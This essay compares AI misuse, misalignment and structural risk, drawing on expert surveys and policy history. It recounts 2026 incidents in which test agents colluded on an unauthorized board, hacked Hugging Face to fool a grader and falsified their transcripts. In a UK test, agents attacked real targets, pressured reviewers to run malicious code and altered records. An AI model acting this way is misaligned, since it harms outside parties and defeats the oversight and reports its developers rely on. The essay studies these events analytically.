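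Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it, but retraining it requires special access, and changing its internal activity usually requires the weights. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill can do all three.

One objection is that companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, which is a form of alignment that reduces misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model not trained to be helpful would be much less dangerous, and that a small amount of further training can remove the refusals. This reply is only partly convincing, because some of the danger comes from information a model contains before any of this training, and a skilled attacker might extract it from an unhelpful model.

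Even if the tradeoff is real, alignment may be worth it. Let *a* be the chance that a powerful system obeys its operators, *t* the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and *u* the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is

(1 − a)t + au.

Suppose *t* is 30 percent and *u* is 10 percent. Raising *a* from 50 to 90 percent increases misuse risk from 5 to 9 percentage points but cuts misalignment risk from 15 to 3, so the total falls from 20 to 12 percent. If *u* were 40 percent, perhaps because a dictator controlled the system, the same change would raise the total from 35 to 39 percent. More obedience lowers the total risk only when disobedient systems are more dangerous than the people who control obedient ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate *t* or *u*, and they agree that alignment could be worth pursuing even if it always increased misuse.

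The formula also treats obedience as all or nothing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a partly aligned system could pose both risks, because it could be obedient enough to carry out one disastrous order but not obedient enough to stay under control.

### Methods that might avoid the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend robustness, control and, above all, good governance. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behavior stable in unfamiliar situations and under attack, so it could stop users from talking a model into helping them cause harm. It would do little to stop a developer who gave the system bad goals. They concede in a footnote that a perfectly robust system might be more dangerous if its goals were wrong, because nobody could redirect it. Robustness therefore has a milder version of the same tradeoff.

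Control methods limit the damage a system can do even if it is trying to evade them, for example by monitoring its actions and restricting its access. Monitoring that also considers who is using the system could catch a terrorist as well as a disobedient agent. But the developer runs the monitoring, so it may not prevent misuse by the developer. If control lets a developer get useful work from a system that would otherwise be too unreliable, it could also let the developer use that system for a coup.

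Governance is the most promising of the three. Outside inspections, liability for harm and checks on customers could lower both *t* and *u* in the formula. If they halved *u* from 10 to 5 percent when *a* was 90 percent, the total risk would fall from 12 to 7.5 percent. Less racing between developers would probably reduce both risks too. Some policies involve a tradeoff, though. Publishing a powerful model's weights gives more people the chance to misuse it, but it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few companies from holding all the power.

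An AI system that accepts correction from its operators is easier to stop if its aims are wrong, but anyone who takes control of it can also give it worse aims. A system that resisted misuse on its own initiative would be harder for criminals to exploit, but also harder for its developer to fix. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that papers on alignment methods include a short assessment of how people could misuse them. This would take little effort and would show how many methods make misuse easier. They examined only a few methods and call their conclusion speculative.

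### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The models "were told to hack", according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, but not to break into another company's servers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of their tasks were impossible because of faults in the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what the agents did next. About 1,200 of them made contact on an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began.

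METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face's investigation had indicated that they wanted the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They expected an automated grader to check how they had got those answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

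In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined because it might help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help one another. A few agents coordinated much of the work. Some recruited agents that had little computing budget left and pressed them to give up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something. This resembles the case of the misaligned system that recruits an extremist, except that the recruits were AI systems. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

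The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents usually seemed to be trying to deceive the grader rather than people.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they would study and could remove confidential information from what they published. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked, the two subjects on which later interpretations of the attack disagree most.

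### Rival readings of the attack

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the attack a warning about loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions, all present in the attack, that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The immediate lesson the panel draws is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

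Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how specialists disagreed about the attack. AI safety researchers largely saw it as an alignment crisis that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw it as a company's failure to take basic precautions.

Kapoor and Narayanan lean toward the security side. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that an extra dollar spent on control will probably achieve more than one spent on alignment. But they don't think old security methods are enough, because the problem of controlling ever more capable agents is still unsolved. They also admit they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

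Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the label "misalignment". They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because an agent with a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach that goal will take a harmful shortcut. They want companies held liable, and they warn against reading an agent's written reasoning as evidence of a humanlike mind.

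The impossible tasks support their account of the incentives. But their conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can build a system that predictably does something the company doesn't want. The label also doesn't require a humanlike mind. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it is enough that the system contained information that its developer would object, and the agents' written reasoning is at least good evidence that it did.

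Most of these readings are compatible as explanations of the July attack, because better training, better isolation or solvable tasks might each have prevented it. The camps disagree more about future attacks. Suppose that agents try to leave their test environment 1,000 times a year and succeed once in 200 attempts. Halving either the number of attempts or the success rate would reduce escapes from 5 to 2.5 a year. But if more capable agents learn to plan around the barriers, the success rate will rise, and a company that improved only its barriers would have to keep improving them. The panel is right that stopping this attack doesn't settle whether the barriers will hold. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they can, given enough investment.

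### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

California's case depends more on what OpenAI knew than on the agents' goals. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and deliberately left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

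That wording leaves room for negligence as well as recklessness. There were warning signs. METR reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and a model had gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26, twelve days before the main board appeared. The key legal question is when OpenAI's staff learned of these events. OpenAI has said it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. If so, recklessness would be harder to prove, but the delay would be evidence of poor monitoring.

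An escape can also be foreseeable even if an attack on a particular company isn't. Few people could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face to study a grading check that didn't exist. But a company that trains agents to hack and then loses track of them can reasonably expect them to hack something. California also argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because of the risk they pose to the public and to critical infrastructure (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it was creating a framework to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals.

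### Filing the incident

The major schemes classify the attack differently, and each classification omits something that would help prevent another:

| Scheme | Category | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, accidents and structural risk | Accident | The agents' reasoning acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AI | OpenAI's weak precautions, which belong under organizational risks |
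| Google DeepMind | Misalignment | The test environment and the faulty tasks |
| Critch and Russell | Type 3 (worse than expected) or Type 4 (willful indifference), depending on what OpenAI expected | What training taught the agents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | The difference between a breakdown and competent pursuit of a wrong aim |
| AI Risk Repository | Intentional, by AI, before deployment | The people who designed and supervised the test |

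Critch and Russell's types are for harm to a whole society, so this attack fits them only by analogy.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* uses a finer set of labels and lists goal misgeneralization among the warning signs. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere. The label may be right, but if training directly rewarded the agents for getting high scores by any means, reward hacking would describe the problem better, and engineers would start by changing the rewards. METR's investigation did not cover training, so it doesn't show which label fits.

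The attack would not count as misuse under any of these schemes, since no person is known to have wanted it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that no human directed the individual steps. But the attack used hacking skills that a criminal would also want, and if California is right, OpenAI had removed safeguards that normally keep customers from using those skills. A developer that thinks of those safeguards only as protection against malicious customers will see little reason to keep them during a test with no customers. Some tests require a model that doesn't refuse to hack, and in those tests the environment has to provide the protection that the model's refusals normally would.

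## Which sources of catastrophe experts rate as most likely

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot estimate the likelihood of one from past cases, and a single attack on a software platform is too little evidence to use instead. They ask experts for estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, is one of the most detailed attempts to collect these estimates for each risk.

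The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. They considered the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository's taxonomy. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected it to be by 2030.

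They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments carry on as before and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average chances of catastrophe for six of the risks, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available:

| Risk | Closest source | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
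|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Several | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | Misuse or structural risk | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural risk | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | Mostly error | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

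The 17 percent figure for misalignment is the sum of the 9 percent that remained with mitigations and the 8 points that mitigations removed. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10 percent with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent).

The team's list of the five most severe risks includes false information and omits misalignment because it ranks risks by average severity. Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Suppose severity is scored from 5 (catastrophic) down to 1 (negligible). A risk with a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic, 30 percent severe, 30 percent substantial, 15 percent minor and 5 percent negligible averages 3.45. So does a risk with a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic,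 40 percent severe, 35 percent substantial and 15 percent minor. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) treated the five as the most likely causes of catastrophe, although experts gave misalignment a higher probability of catastrophe than false information.

### How far to trust the ranking

The intervals overlap so much that another group of experts could easily rank the top risks differently. They also measure only how much the average might vary between such groups, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out that the whole profession is too worried or too relaxed.

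The categories overlap too. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or a fault, so the first row of the table is little help in judging whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. One expert listed Adam Raine's suicide under competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition leads companies to build chatbots that say whatever keeps people talking.

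A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, which implies a value of $100,000 per death if the thresholds are equivalent. An expert could therefore have had a stock market crash in mind, although Axios wrote of harm that "could kill millions". The example for infrastructure was "multiple countries without power", which, taken literally, would include the Iberian blackout of 2025, even though it was over within a day.

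The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They also admit that the levels aren't equivalent across areas, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Experts rated only their own fields, which helped because few people understand both hiring discrimination and biological weapons. But people often choose a field because it worries them, which may have raised their ratings. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, and their answers put it level with weapons in the second scenario. In a separate question, all the experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27 percent, and power centralization second with 24 percent.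 Misalignment was not in the top five. These answers make the high ranking of weapons and power centralization more credible, though "concern" is vaguer than a probability.

The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe from any source. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance, it would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85,

or 85 percent. If the risks were different descriptions of the same few events, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the figure for the likeliest one. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers caution against combining the figures into a single total.

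It is also unclear how much of the harm the experts would have expected without AI. One expert, commenting on unequal performance across groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the increase over a world without AI. Cybercrime, for example, would cost a great deal even without AI, so two experts who agreed about the facts could give very different answers depending on which they counted.

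### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. Among industries, they rated information, national security and finance as the most exposed. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

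A similar gap exists in aviation, where passengers die in crashes but engineers and regulators have to prevent them. Liability, enforced standards and inspections give those responsible a reason to act. The researchers argue that these are weak or absent for AI, so developers can profit from taking risks that fall mostly on others. One expert pointed out that rival companies' recklessness also endangers developers' own employees.

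Not everyone accepted this division. One expert compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would eventually make only blunt knives. The comparison works better for a person who asks a chatbot to write a scam than for an AI agent that breaks into a company without being asked. Better data could help settle who is vulnerable, but the disagreement over who is responsible is largely about values.

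### Earlier surveys

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies, which they summarized in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the chance that each of several scenarios was responsible.

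Three of the scenarios involved misalignment. In the first, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In the second, many systems that have learned to seek influence escape human control. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The other two were a war that AI made possible or much worse, and other deliberate misuse of AI. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

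The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50 percent. On average, war and misuse together received 26 percent. The survey's design may partly explain why researchers appeared to consider misalignment the main danger. Three of the six options were misalignment scenarios, so someone with no opinion who divided 100 percent equally among the options would also give misalignment 50 percent. If the survey had divided misuse into biological, cyber and political scenarios, the balance might have been different.

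Individual answers varied widely, however. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while nearly everyone gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Respondents' median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also warned that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

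Larger surveys have mostly asked about AI as a whole. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. AI Impacts, which has run several such surveys, puts the median machine learning researcher's estimate of extinction risk at 5 to 10 percent. These figures show widespread concern, but they don't indicate whether misuse or misalignment is the more likely cause.

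In written comments for a newer survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts differed on the sources of catastrophic risk. One said the biggest misconception was that this risk comes from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating harm to society. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

### The case for misalignment

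The main reason to rank misalignment first is that its results might be permanent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the usual argument. A misaligned system can pursue its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running and nobody changes the goal. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, and if it is more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may get only one chance to do so.

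After most disasters, survivors can rebuild and change the rules. A misaligned system in control of the world could prevent both. This could make misalignment the most important risk even if it were much less likely than a large terrorist attack.

Some of the Delphi experts objected that AI has no goals of its own. One expert replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through a task list it wrote for itself. Completing those tasks is a goal in the relevant sense, whether or not it resembles a human desire. The expert added that there would be "mayhem" if the same thing happened to an airline regulator's passenger records.

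Another expert accepted the danger but expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures over the next five years, rather than one superintelligence causing a decisive failure. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither prediction perfectly. It involved many agents and did limited damage, but the agents cooperated on a scale that separate small failures would not have produced. OpenAI and Hugging Face recovered, so the attack is weak evidence that people would be unable to.

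A dictatorship could also last indefinitely, so permanence is not unique to misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes a scenario in which an ideological movement gains a large lead in AI and imposes its values on everyone else.

### The case for misuse

Many criminals, terrorists and aggressive governments already want to do harm and lack only the means, so a model that supplies the means could be dangerous even if its training went perfectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly argues that war has clear routes to mass destruction and far more precedent than an AI takeover.

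The strongest recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the Delphi study, told Burnham that AI is especially good at coding and that most modern infrastructure depends on software (*These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026, a year after the experts gave their answers (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

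Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many, but not all, of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

These figures show that misuse is common and growing, but not that it will be catastrophic. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Many small breaches might cost a lot of money without bringing a society closer to collapse. But an attacker who can try more often is more likely to find a hospital network or power company that has neglected its security.

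The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet or leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled reverse genetics, a technique scientists can use to build viruses from genetic code. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks.

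The trial is better evidence than a written test, because someone who can answer questions about a virus may still contaminate every sample. It suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in mid-2025. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 4 of 76 people had finished with the internet alone and 8 of 77 with AI, the success rate would have nearly doubled, but the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, and models have improved a lot since then.

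The Delphi study gives a single figure of 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks combined. Cyberattacks happen constantly, and most do limited damage. A successful biological attack would be very rare but could kill millions. Someone deciding how to divide money between network security and controls on biological models would need separate estimates, because the two dangers call for almost entirely different measures.

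### The case for structural risk

Racing could deserve priority even though the experts rated it below weapons, because it makes other dangers worse. Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One expert raised their scores between rounds after reading others' comments and concluding that competition could lead to many severe harms, through pressure to release systems early and neglect safety. For much the same reason, another gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with an average of about 14 percent. AI Impacts adds that AI could intensify competition by doing more of the planning, selling and fighting.

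A risk factor's share of the total overlaps with the shares of the hazards it worsens, as the earlier example of racing and misalignment showed. The 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics therefore doesn't measure how much safer the world would be without a race. An expert who attributed most race-related disasters to the weapon or the misaligned system would have given competition a low figure, even if they thought ending the race would prevent nearly all of those disasters.

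Experts' estimate for competitive dynamics was 58 percent lower in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, compared with about 47 percent lower for misalignment and 43 percent for weapons. This might mean that racing is the easiest of the three to fix. One expert thought that companies could do "very easy things" about it, such as forming a jointly owned insurance company whose members would police one another. But the difficulty with a race is that nobody wants to go first, and part of the reduction may come from assuming that organizations and governments will make an effort anyway. The scenario was also deliberately vague, so experts may have imagined different policies.

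The practical case for working on races depends on whether a binding agreement is achievable. Work on misalignment or network security can begin at one company, and it has some value even if every rival refuses to cooperate.

### Extinction and longer horizons

A ranking of possible catastrophes can change completely if the question is about extinction. Suppose that, in every five-year period, misuse has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and misalignment has a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 misuse catastrophes leads to human extinction, compared with 1 in 50 misalignment catastrophes, because a misaligned system might prevent any recovery. If these invented rates stay constant, the results are:

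| Outcome | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe within 5 years | 20% | 10% |
| Extinction within 5 years | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Any catastrophe within 100 years | 99% | 88% |
| Extinction within 100 years | 0.4% | 4% |

Misuse is twice as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe in the next five years, but misalignment is ten times as likely to cause extinction. Over a century, each would almost certainly cause at least one catastrophe, so there is little point in asking which is more likely to do so. It would be more useful to ask how many catastrophes there will be and whether people can recover from them.

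Estimates fall steeply as the threshold for catastrophe rises. In forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The highest of these is about one sixtieth of the Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities. The stricter threshold must explain some of this gap, but the choice of participants may also contribute. The Delphi researchers note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

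The five-year horizon probably also favors misuse because the attackers and many of their methods already exist. The most dangerous forms of misalignment require systems that can outmaneuver their overseers, and a gradual loss of human influence could take decades. If misalignment had a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the first five years, and that chance doubled every five years, it would reach 32 percent in the fifth five-year period. If the chance for misuse stayed at 20 percent, misuse would be ten times as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe in the first period but less likely in the fifth.

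Faster progress in AI would bring that crossover forward, perhaps to within the five years the experts were considering. One expert expected that by 2030, models would reliably complete software tasks that take a human engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that a misaligned model with this ability could carry out sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another thought AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Both wrote in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face provided a case relevant to their disagreement.

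## How risk categories shaped policy and research

Governments and companies had to choose which AI dangers to test for, long before experts had compared them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit, grouped the risks of advanced AI as misuse, loss of control and societal harms. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An agency's plans, teams and tests are better evidence of what it does than its name, which can change even if the work stays the same.

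### Britain's institute before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests: abilities that would help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change".

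Ten days later, in a statement on the UK Parliament's site, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name reflected what the team had always prioritized, and that other government programs dealt with bias. The 2023 plan contradicts the first claim, but the institute may have done little of the work on bias that it had planned, since its public list of blog posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, has no entry on the subject from 2024.

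The table compares the 2023 plan with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and with later entries on the public list.

| Planned in 2023 | Research agenda of May 2025 | Examples of later work |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Tests of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools |
| Strength of safeguards | Safeguard analysis | A new way to break the best-defended models |
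| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Tests of Claude models for misalignment |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence | Large experiments on political persuasion |
| Effects on democracy and institutions | Societal resilience | A study of 177,000 tools that AI agents use |
| Bias and discrimination | No research area | None listed |

Work on misalignment did not shrink. In March 2025, weeks after the renaming, the AI Security Institute was hiring for one team against misuse and two against loss of control. The institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explained that safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand a misaligned system that deliberately subverts them. One of the loss-of-control teams therefore studied ways to contain such systems. The other worked on alignment, because the institute expected containment to become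 unreliable as AI grew more capable.

The public list has only one summary from before the renaming that mentions loss of control. At least a dozen later entries concern control, sabotage or misalignment. The institute also published more on other subjects, so the increase doesn't show that misalignment took a larger share of its effort. But in February 2026 it announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects and that the government and its partners had raised the total funding to £27 million.

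The AI Security Institute describes misalignment as a security problem, so its use of "security" evidently covers more than threats from human enemies. Its *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", even when the systems may try to do so.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticized the UK institute's partnership with a defense ministry laboratory as a turn toward military uses of AI. The public list is not enough to confirm or rule this out, because the UK institute withholds some of its methods and aims as too sensitive to publish.

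In 2025 the institute added a societal resilience team, which planned to study overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and unstable markets caused by many AI agents interacting. These topics go beyond both misuse and misalignment. The last is a structural risk, so in this respect the institute's program was broader than the word "security" in its name suggests.

### America's "demonstrable risks"

The American announcement was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). He wanted CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,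 2025).

Some of the work continued. CAISI stayed within the standards agency NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. The American and British institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The United States also remained in the international network of such institutes (AI Security Institute, 2026), though the network no longer has "safety" in its name.

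Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said CAISI kept the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability toward innovation and speed. The joint tests support MacKenzie's view on cyberattacks. They provide little evidence about misalignment, which Lutnick did not include among his examples.

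The word "demonstrable" may have mattered more than the new name, because it selects dangers by the evidence for them, whatever their source. In June 2025, real cyberattacks had already happened, while most evidence of misalignment came from experiments. An agency that waits for a demonstration will start late on any new danger. Misalignment would have met the same standard by the summer of 2026, however, when AI agents attacked real organizations during tests.

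### What companies test for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy that METR studied in its original 2024 report used thresholds for dangerous capabilities. These capabilities typically included helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, self-copying by a model, and automating AI research.

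Biology and hacking suit this kind of test because experts can check whether a laboratory instruction is correct, and software can check whether an attack worked. By May 2025 the British institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests. Its founders had argued that only governments could test for some national security dangers, because the work required very sensitive knowledge.

A single success can prove that a model is able to do something. Misalignment tests have to establish what a model tends to do, which takes many more attempts. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one attack in *n* runs is

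1 − 0.999^n.

With 122 runs, testers would have about an 11 percent chance of catching the harmful behavior, so they would probably conclude that the model was harmless. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. If the model could detect tests and behaved better in them, even 3,000 runs might not be enough.

Evaluations came to cover misalignment gradually. The early thresholds for self-copying measured whether a model could escape its developer, but not whether it would try. In November 2025 the British institute reported tests for misalignment on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. With Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out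 that the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored use. It concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring than on tests beforehand.

The split of published safety research between misuse and misalignment is harder to determine. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of 3,555 papers separates ethics from safety, so it doesn't show this split. Any count would also need a rule for classifying work that addresses both risks. For example, the British institute built a test of whether agents can break out of a sealed computing environment, which is relevant whether a criminal orders the escape or the agent decides on it alone.

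### A misuse test that found misalignment

On July 28, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been testing how well AI agents could hack, partly to learn whether criminals could misuse them. Its *Incident Report* explains that it had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see their full abilities.

Agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent pressed human reviewers and their AI coding tools to run malicious code, then altered earlier records when people questioned it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber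 Tests*. OpenAI said that in both of its model's actions, the model used the internet in ways the instructions prohibited.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

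If the model had no way of knowing that its targets were real, Google DeepMind's scheme would classify the attack as a mistake, and better information might prevent another. But the model's answers to direct questions suggest that it often had the information and acted anyway, which is closer to misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing around it is real.

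Anthropic reported four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions.

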